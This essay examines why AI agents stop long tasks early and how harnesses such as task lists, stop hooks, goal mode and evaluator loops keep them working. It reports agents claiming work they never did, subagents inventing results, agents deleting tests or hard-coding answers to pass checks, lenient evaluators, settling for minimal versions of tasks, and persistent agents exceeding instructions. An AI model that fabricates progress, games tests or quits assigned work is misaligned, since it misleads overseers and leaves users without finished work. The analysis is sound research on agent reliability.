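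Kirgis and colleagues think the agents stopped because they misjudge what they can do in an hour. The models learned from human data, but an agent can read and edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, which no person can do. The researchers cite GPT-5.5's "Reprompted" entry on the PostTrainBench leaderboard as a similar case. The timing studies by Garikaparthi and by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fit this explanation because agents in both mostly overestimated how long their tasks would take.

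But human time estimates alone don't explain why the agent stopped. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a human researcher might have spent every remaining hour improving the paper, so an agent that judged time as a person does should have kept revising too. An agent's misjudgment of its own speed also matters less for experiments, because a nine-hour training job takes nine hours whether a person or an agent starts it.

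The agents may also have lost track of the instruction to use their budgets as they lost earlier context. Both exceeded the paper length limit and ignored exploration rules they had acknowledged earlier, and one never used its paid credit for the strongest review tool. The harness compacted old messages during the runs, and a software bug forced it to restart the agent's session 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run. Each restart lost some of the accumulated context.

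Training is another possible cause. The TabPFN agent's margins of 3.5 and 2 hours resemble the margin that Opus 5.5 leaves before deadlines on OWE-Bench, and a penalty for missing deadlines could teach a model to leave such a margin. Kirgis and colleagues did not try two messages that could help separate these explanations. Repeating the budget instruction just as the agent is about to stop should help if it has forgotten the instruction. Telling the agent how quickly it can revise a paper should help if it misjudges its speed.

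### Ending a run and abandoning an idea

The agents made their more damaging decisions days before they stopped. An agent can abandon a good research direction on the first day and keep working on other ideas until the last minute, so a prompt at the end to continue would come too late to correct the mistake.

The Personas agent planned to evaluate three methods, but after a quick test of one gave some basic positive results, it ignored the other two. The harness was supposed to prevent this by blocking the agent from writing its paper for the first 48 hours, but a subagent could lift the block if it judged the exploration sufficient.

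The TabPFN agent rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no detector of the kind requested could work. It had more than 100 hours left but never changed its approach again. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called the argument "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful signals. He also said those signals don't work in his experience. So the agent may have been right to drop these ideas, but it hadn't shown that every other idea would fail.

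Both agents often rejected their ideas after small experiments that could easily have missed a real effect. Suppose an idea has a 30% chance of being right, and that a small experiment detects a right idea only 30% of the time but never supports a wrong one. If the experiment finds nothing, the chance that the idea is right falls only to 23%:

0.30 × 0.70 / (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70) = 0.23

If a larger experiment that detects a right idea 90% of the time found nothing, the chance that the idea is right would fall to 4%. An agent that treats a failure in a smaller experiment as equally conclusive will abandon good ideas too soon. The agents in the study tried their most ambitious idea first, so this habit left them working on their weakest ideas.

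They then kept working on those weak ideas for too long. When reviewers questioned the basis of a paper, the agents narrowed its claims and added caveats. David Africa, an author of the original Personas paper, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one." The agents could have started again by giving the question to a subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but they rarely did. Research agents in general may explore too little, since the survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that they cover a narrower range of questions than people do.

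For this reason, Kirgis and colleagues suspect that even several more weeks would have produced longer papers with the same central faults. The expert reviewers objected mainly to the choice of data and experiments and to the reasoning, not to the amount of work. The 24-hour extension supports this view, because it produced neither a successful new method nor an acceptable paper.

The value of the unused hours therefore depends on what the agent would have done with them. Seven more hours of adding caveats would have achieved very little. Starting again on the second day, with more than 100 hours left, might have helped a great deal, but nobody made the agents do that.

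The study's design may also have encouraged the TabPFN agent to settle for a negative result. The agents had to produce a paper and couldn't instead report that they had found nothing worth publishing. An agent that ran out of promising ideas might therefore write a weak paper about its failures.

### A repeat run that used its whole model budget

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. This harness didn't let the agent stop while it had budget left. If the agent tried to, a separate copy of the model reviewed the paper and sent back comments, and the agent resumed work.

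The agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining. It used most of the money moving between hypotheses before it began testing one on a larger scale. The few hundred dollars left for writing paid for only a couple of drafts. The result made no novel contribution, its figures were poorly formatted, and its experiments were still too small. The run improved on the earlier one in one respect. The agent tested its work on data that had changed in the real world, whereas the Opus agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes.

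This repeat shows that an agent can use its whole model budget and still do poor research. The agent spent that budget so quickly that most of its time became useless, which shows why a harness has to manage several budgets together. But this was a single run with a different model and harness, so it can't show how much the Opus agent would have gained from a similar loop.

### Limits of the study and later work

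The study consists of five runs on two questions: two trials, two main runs and the repeat. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and because they had answered the same questions themselves, they may have preferred their own approaches. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, which could influence how they design and interpret such tests. Their co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or became fixed on their early conclusions. The team has released its logs and reviews, so others can check these judgements.

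The team plans to test more papers, newer models and better harnesses, and to repeat the evaluation regularly. It couldn't use Claude Fable 5 for the research runs because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), the Chinese text of an August news report from *Nature*, says the team is still improving its harness and running tests, and cites an expert who thinks a harness with stricter controls would solve some of the problems. The team doesn't appear to have published results for newer models yet.

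A larger test from October found much more false reporting. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) gave nine agents published science papers and unpublished ideas for follow-up work from scientists at US national laboratories. Each agent wrote 15 papers. None of the 135 met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent never did or reported numbers that contradicted its records.

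Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no false results in the final papers. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent caught every case. The researchers had told it to check the subagents' work, which may partly explain why.

### Choosing an easy version of the task

An agent can also do too little because it sets itself a small target at the start. AI Village's *AIs finetune their own leader* (Shoshannah Tekofsky, July 2026) describes a case from a project in which several AI agents work together in public. The agents, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, had to train a model to lead them.

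They chose a very small model, Qwen3-8B, and first trained it on 35 examples. Their training set never grew beyond 89, although even simple behaviours usually need hundreds or thousands. On the tenth attempt, they got a leader running, but it could only send chat messages. On the third day, the project's staff told them to use the most capable model available, Kimi K2.6, and they trained it on 22 examples.

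The agents had focused on making training fast and cheap, although nobody had asked them to. Tekofsky suggests that an AI assistant may try to do "the smallest version of the task that a human might mean." Fu's coding agents similarly aimed for a result that would barely pass. An agent could also choose a small version of the task because it assumes its user wants to save money, even if it judges its work accurately and would keep working if given a larger target.

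Tekofsky notes that agents a year earlier had often made the opposite mistake. They once planned a human-subjects experiment with 90 conditions and more than 200 participants, but had no means of running it. But those older agents weren't necessarily more persistent. AI Village's review of 2025 says that models from spring 2025 abandoned goals and "gave up in despair", while models from the following winter stayed on task through setbacks.

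Once the new leader was running, it told the other agents never to pause, and they spent 20 hours over five days building a working dashboard of the project's activity. So the same agents that had settled for 22 training examples could keep working when another agent kept giving them tasks. This was one uncontrolled run, and the task had changed from training a model to building a dashboard, so the leader's orders may not have been the only cause of the improvement.

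## Deployed coding agents and the methods that keep them working

Companies that sell coding agents describe their agents stopping early, and recommend remedies, in engineering posts and user guides. They rarely report how often this happens, so this evidence is weaker than the benchmark results. But it covers ordinary use and shows how the problem has changed from one model to the next.

### Early stops that Anthropic found in its own models

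Anthropic's post *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) discusses agents that build software over many sessions, each starting with no memory of the one before. When Anthropic asked only for a clone of its chat site, claude.ai, even Claude Opus 4.5 fell short. Sometimes the agent tried to build everything at once and ran out of context with a feature half written. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that some features worked and declare the job done.

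A mistaken belief about progress explains this second failure well. In the new session, the agent could see the existing features but had no record of the ones still missing.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a different trigger in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrapped up tasks early as it sensed its context limit approaching. This behaviour is sometimes called "context anxiety". Compaction didn't stop it, so Anthropic used context resets, in which the harness clears the context window and starts a fresh agent with a written handover of the previous agent's work and the next steps. When Anthropic ran the same harness with Opus 4.5, the model no longer wrapped up early and the resets were "dead weight". Rajasekaran (2026), who works at Anthropic, writes in *Harness design for long-running application development* that Opus 4.5 largely, rather than entirely, removed the behaviour.

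Because only the model changed, the tendency must have come largely from Sonnet 4.5, not the harness. The comparison also supports one of the rival explanations, that an agent may stop because its context window is filling up, but it can't show what made the difference, since the two models differ in much more than how they handle context.

The problem persists in newer models. Anthropic's current general guide, *Prompting best practices*, still warns that an agent may wrap up its work as it nears the context limit. It also lists "early stopping in long agent prompts" as a topic for Claude Haiku 5.5 and "finishing long tasks" for Claude Fable 5.2.

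### Runs that stall on a progress report

Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, often stops working to report its progress. ITHome, a Chinese technology news site, gives an example in its article on the prompting guide that Anthropic published within days of the release. A developer leaves an agent to migrate a codebase overnight and finds the next morning that it stopped after reporting that it had migrated three endpoints (addresses at which a program accepts requests) and would now migrate the other two and add the tests.

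The guide lists four ways an unattended run can stall like this:

- The model writes a long summary and announces its next step, but doesn't call a tool to carry it out.
- It asks whether the user minds if it continues, then waits for an answer.
- It lists decisions for the user, although by its own account none of them prevents it from doing the remaining work.
- It stops to summarise because its turn has become long or it has just finished a stage.

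Anthropic advises treating a reply without a tool call as a report, not as proof of completion. The model may send such a reply because it has finished, because it is stuck, or to update the user on its progress. A harness that ends the run on every text-only reply treats all three cases as success.

ITHome points out that Anthropic advertises Opus 5.5 for its more active communication and clearer summaries, the same habit that stalls an unattended run.

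Some changes to Anthropic's API add to the confusion. Developers can't work around the problem by requiring a tool call in every reply, because Opus 5.5 rejects requests that force one. The limit on reply length now covers the model's thinking as well as its text, so an old setting may cut a reply off partway. The API also hides the model's progress notes between tool calls by default, so a user might think a working agent has frozen and cancel the run.

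Other models stall in similar ways. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* reports that on long unattended tasks, the model sometimes describes its next step instead of taking it, or asks permission for something the user has already requested, so users have to reply "continue" or "go ahead". The developers of OpenClaw, the open-source harness from the week-long research projects, found that OpenAI's GPT-5 models could stop after planning the work.

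A user of the code editor Cursor reported the same problem in *Agent ends turn after updateTodos only*, a forum thread about GPT-5.5. The agent worked for 73 seconds, updated its to-do list, wrote that it would save its changes to a file, and ended its turn without editing anything. The user reproduced the problem in a new chat with a prompt that demanded all the edits in that turn. This is a single report, and the cause could be how Cursor connects to the model.

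### How a harness keeps a run going

Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* explains that an ordinary session ends when the model judges that it has finished or needs more information. Remedies for stopping too early either give the model a better basis for that judgement or let something else decide when to stop.

A feature list gives later sessions a record of what is done and what remains. In Anthropic's November 2025 harness, the opening session turned the user's request into a file of requirements, more than 200 of them for the claude.ai clone. Each had a description, steps for testing it and a mark for whether it passed, initially "false". According to panqiwei's summary of Anthropic's post in *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, each later session reads the progress notes, picks one feature, builds it, tests it in a browser and updates its mark. The agent may not edit anything else in the list,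 which bars it from deleting requirements to make the project look finished.

The Opus 5.5 guide uses a simpler task list that the model ticks off as it works. When a turn ends, the harness checks the list. In the overnight example, two endpoints and their tests are still open and the agent hasn't reported an obstacle, so the harness sends the agent a message listing those items, with an instruction to continue or explain what is blocking it. Alternatively, the developer can define completion in advance and have a smaller model check the work against that definition after every turn. If the work falls short, the agent receives the smaller model's reasons as its next message.

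ITHome's account also includes a cap. After two or three automatic continuations with no progress on the same task, the harness should stop and call in a person. Put together, the procedure looks like this:

```
when the agent replies without a tool call:
    if the work meets the standard:
        end the run
    else if the agent has named a real obstacle,
         or 3 continuations have brought no progress:
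        stop and ask a person to review it
    else:
        list what is unfinished and tell the agent to continue
```

Several products include some version of this loop.

| Method | What decides whether the run may end | What prevents an endless loop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop hook (Claude Code) | A script, such as a set of tests | The harness lets the turn end after 8 blocks in a row |
| Goal mode (Claude Code) | A separate model checks a written condition | The harness eventually stops a stalled run |
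| Strict mode (OpenClaw) | The harness rejects a reply that only contains a plan | After a retry, the harness marks the run as blocked |
| Restart loop | A script reads the task file | A limit set by the developer |

A stop hook is a script that runs when the agent tries to end its turn, and it suits tasks with a clear test. Anthropic's *Best practices*, part of the Claude Code documentation, recommends stop hooks and goal mode for unattended runs. In goal mode, which Anthropic added in May 2026, the user types a condition, for example that every test in one folder passes. VentureBeat's *Claude Code's /goals separates the agent that works* reports that Haiku, Anthropic's small model, checks the condition by default. A small model is enough because it only has to decide whether the condition holds. If the condition doesn't hold, the agent keeps working.

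An agent's goal can also be to spend a set budget. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated their research project in OpenAI's Codex, the loop kept the agent working until it had spent its money, whatever the quality of the paper. A loop with a written condition can end as soon as the work is good enough, but somebody has to be able to check that condition, and "write a paper worth accepting" is much harder to check than "all tests pass".

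A restart loop doesn't rely on one agent to keep working. A script starts an agent, which reads the task file, does some of the work, updates the file and exits. The script then starts another, and so on until no tasks remain. In *Long-running Agents*, an overview for programmers, Osmani says a developer can build such a system in an evening from a short script and a data file. If an agent exits early, the only loss is the time the next one needs to find its place. But if an agent wrongly marks a task as finished, later agents repeat the mistake because they read the same file.

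Developers can also change the prompt. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic suggests telling the model that the user isn't watching and can't answer questions, then asking it to check its last paragraph before ending a turn and, if that paragraph is a plan or a promise, to do the work immediately. Anthropic says the opening statement about the absent user accounts for much of the effect. OpenAI's *Prompt guidance* advises developers to specify the outcome they want and which decisions need the user's input.

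Reminders about the budget need more care. Anthropic's general guide suggests telling the model that the harness will compact its context automatically, so it shouldn't stop early to save tokens. Anthropic's guide for Claude Fable 5, as copied in jc-aiwiki's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, advises against showing the model how many tokens remain. If the harness has to show the number, the guide suggests adding a sentence to assure the model that it has plenty of context left. That seems sensible for a model that might stop to save context, but an agent with a real spending limit still needs to know how much it has left to spend.

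### One run through an evaluator loop

Rajasekaran describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 built a browser-based music production program. The harness had separate planner, builder and evaluator agents. The evaluator could open the program and click through it as a user would.

The planner turned a one-sentence request into a full specification. The builder then worked for more than two hours, tested the program and handed it over. A simple harness would have ended the run at that point.

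The evaluator praised the design but found that several core features were display-only. A user couldn't drag a music clip along the timeline, and there were no panels for playing the instruments or visual editors for the sound effects. The specification required all three features. The builder received this list and resumed work.

In its next review, the evaluator found that the record button switched on and off but didn't capture sound. Users also couldn't split a clip or resize it by dragging its edge, and the effects had plain sliders instead of graphs. The builder got this second list. The finished program was far from professional, but Rajasekaran used its built-in agent to write a short song with a melody and drums. The run took about four hours and cost $124 in tokens.

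The builder had tested the program before handing it over, so it may well have believed the work was complete. But the evaluator's lists would have helped just as much if the builder had known about the gaps and stopped anyway.

Early versions of Rajasekaran's evaluator found real faults, dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. They also tested only the obvious functions. He read the evaluator's logs, looked for judgements he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions. It took several rounds before he found the grading reasonable. He still found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the builder critical of its own work.

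An invented example shows how much leniency matters. Suppose the agent would stop early *k* times before the work is really finished, and that each time the evaluator has a chance *a* of wrongly accepting it. The chance that the run reaches the end is

(1 − a)^k

| Early stops before the work is finished | Wrongly accepts 5% of the time | Wrongly accepts 20% | Wrongly accepts 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
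| 1 | 95% | 80% | 60% |
| 3 | 86% | 51% | 22% |
| 5 | 77% | 33% | 8% |

An evaluator that misses an early stop one time in five is fairly useful if the agent stops early once per run, but if the agent does so five times, about two-thirds of runs will end unfinished. This estimate assumes that each check is an independent chance to catch the problem. In practice, an evaluator that never opens a certain menu will miss the same fault there every time.

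### How much the methods help

Most claims about these remedies rely on vendors' own accounts. Anthropic recommends instructing Fable 5 to check every progress claim against the result of a tool call. The company says this nearly eliminated invented status reports in its tests, even on tasks designed to provoke them, but it gives no figures.

Rajasekaran also compared his full harness with a single agent. Both used Opus 4.5 to build a tool for making simple video games. The single agent's program looked right, but its games didn't respond to the controls. The harness produced a game he could play, but cost more than 20 times as much. The comparison can't show how much the evaluator contributed, because he ran each version only once and the harness's planner had expanded the request into 16 features, so the two builders weren't attempting the same thing.

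He learned more by removing parts of the harness one at a time. Without the planner, the builder started at once and made a program with fewer features. A continuation prompt at the end may not fix this, since an agent that set out to build too little can still finish all of it. Opus 4.5 had needed the harness to divide the work into short stages, but Opus 4.6 did not. The evaluator still helped on work near the limit of the model's ability, but on easier work it only added cost.

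Controlled comparisons from 2026 suggest that the information a harness gives an agent matters more than whether it prevents the agent from stopping. Cai and colleagues' agents completed data-checking and repair tasks only when the harness tracked the pending items, not when it just kept them from stopping. This supports the Opus 5.5 guide's advice to name the unfinished items instead of just writing "continue".

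In Brilliantov and colleagues' tests, GLM 5.2 did better when the harness sent it the time remaining each time it stopped, though it also had extra tools in that session. It did worse when reminders arrived at fixed points during its work. Telling an agent how much time remains may therefore help more when it is about to stop than while it is working.

Gains were also large when PaperBench removed the option to stop and when SkillHorizon tested GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, but both papers changed other parts of the harness at the same time. A cleaner test would compare a bare "continue", a list of unfinished items and a separate evaluator, using the same model, tasks and budget for each. It should also include fresh attempts at the same total cost, because spending more money should by itself be enough to beat a single short run.

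### What forced continuation costs

An agent that lacks a password it needs can't finish no matter how many times it tries, and without a cap on continuations, the developer pays for every attempt. But a low cap abandons some tasks the agent could have solved. If each continuation had a 30% chance of getting a stalled but solvable task moving again, three continuations would rescue 66% of such tasks, and eight would rescue 94%. For a task blocked by a missing password, the extra five would achieve nothing. The best cap therefore depends on how often stalled tasks are really blocked, which a developer can estimate from past runs.

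Continuing can also make good work worse. In an experiment on website design, Rajasekaran ran between 5 and 15 rounds of building and evaluation, and he regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. The designs also tended to grow more complicated with each round. Some OWE-Bench agents kept working past their best design. Saving every version reduces the harm if someone can tell afterwards which was best.

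A loop that requires passing tests gives the agent a reason to tamper with them. An agent that can't fix a bug could delete the test that reveals it, and a stop hook would then let the run end. Anthropic's general guide suggests telling agents that removing or editing tests is unacceptable. Keeping the tests where the agent can't change them would be safer. Even then, the agent may pass the tests without doing the task, like the SpecBench agent that replaced its compiler with a table of stored answers.

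Instructions to be persistent can also make an agent continue when it should ask. Anthropic warns that its prompt for Fable 5.1 may make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests, so the prompt tells the model to stop before destructive actions and real changes of scope. It also covers users who are only describing a problem or thinking aloud. For example, if someone asks why a page loads slowly, the agent should explain the cause and wait, not rewrite the page. Developers have also reported persistent agents exceeding their instructions.

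A fix that one model needs can be unnecessary for a later one. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5 completes full tasks instead of leaving placeholders and, in its general guide, that the model checks its own work well without being told to. Old instructions to verify everything can make Opus 5 check too much, which uses extra time and tokens. The context resets also became unnecessary. Developers therefore need to test their harness again with each new model, and removing one part at a time, as Rajasekaran did, shows which parts still help.

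### What a successful restart implies about the cause

If an agent resumes after a bare "continue" and does useful work, it had the ability and the means to go further. That doesn't always show why it stopped, but the last message before the stop can narrow down the reason.

If an agent stops after writing "Next, I'll migrate the other two endpoints", a false belief that it has finished can't explain the stop, because its own message names work that remains. If it then works for another hour when prompted to continue, a strong learned penalty on long runs is also less likely, because the penalty would still apply after the prompt. The agent may have a habit of handing the conversation back to the user, which the harness treats as the end of the job.

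When an agent has declared the whole job done, it is harder to tell why a "continue" prompt worked. The prompt may have corrected the agent's false belief that it had finished, or it may only have got the agent working again. If "continue" fails but a list of the missing items works, a false belief becomes more likely, although the list could also have helped an agent that didn't know what to do next.

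Sometimes the harness can prevent an early stop just by recognising that a reply is a progress report and returning control to the model. If the model then finishes without new information about the task, it had not decided to abandon the work. Researchers who count such a run as early quitting are partly measuring the harness. But a misread report can't explain the SkillHorizon runs in which the agent confirmed its decision to stop.

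Training may still be responsible for the habit. My guess is that a model trained mostly on conversations may learn to report often and wait for an answer, because in a conversation somebody usually replies. Fixing this would take a different remedy than if the cause were a penalty on long runs, such as training on tasks where nobody answers.

To test these explanations, vendors could use their existing logs to sort text-only stops by whether the agent claimed to be finished, announced a next step, asked a question or reported an obstacle. They could then send every stopped agent the same neutral message and record how much longer it worked and whether the result improved. If most of the gain came from agents that had announced a next step, better harnesses would solve much of the problem. If it came from agents that had claimed to be finished, developers would have more reason to invest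 in evaluators and in training models to judge their own work.
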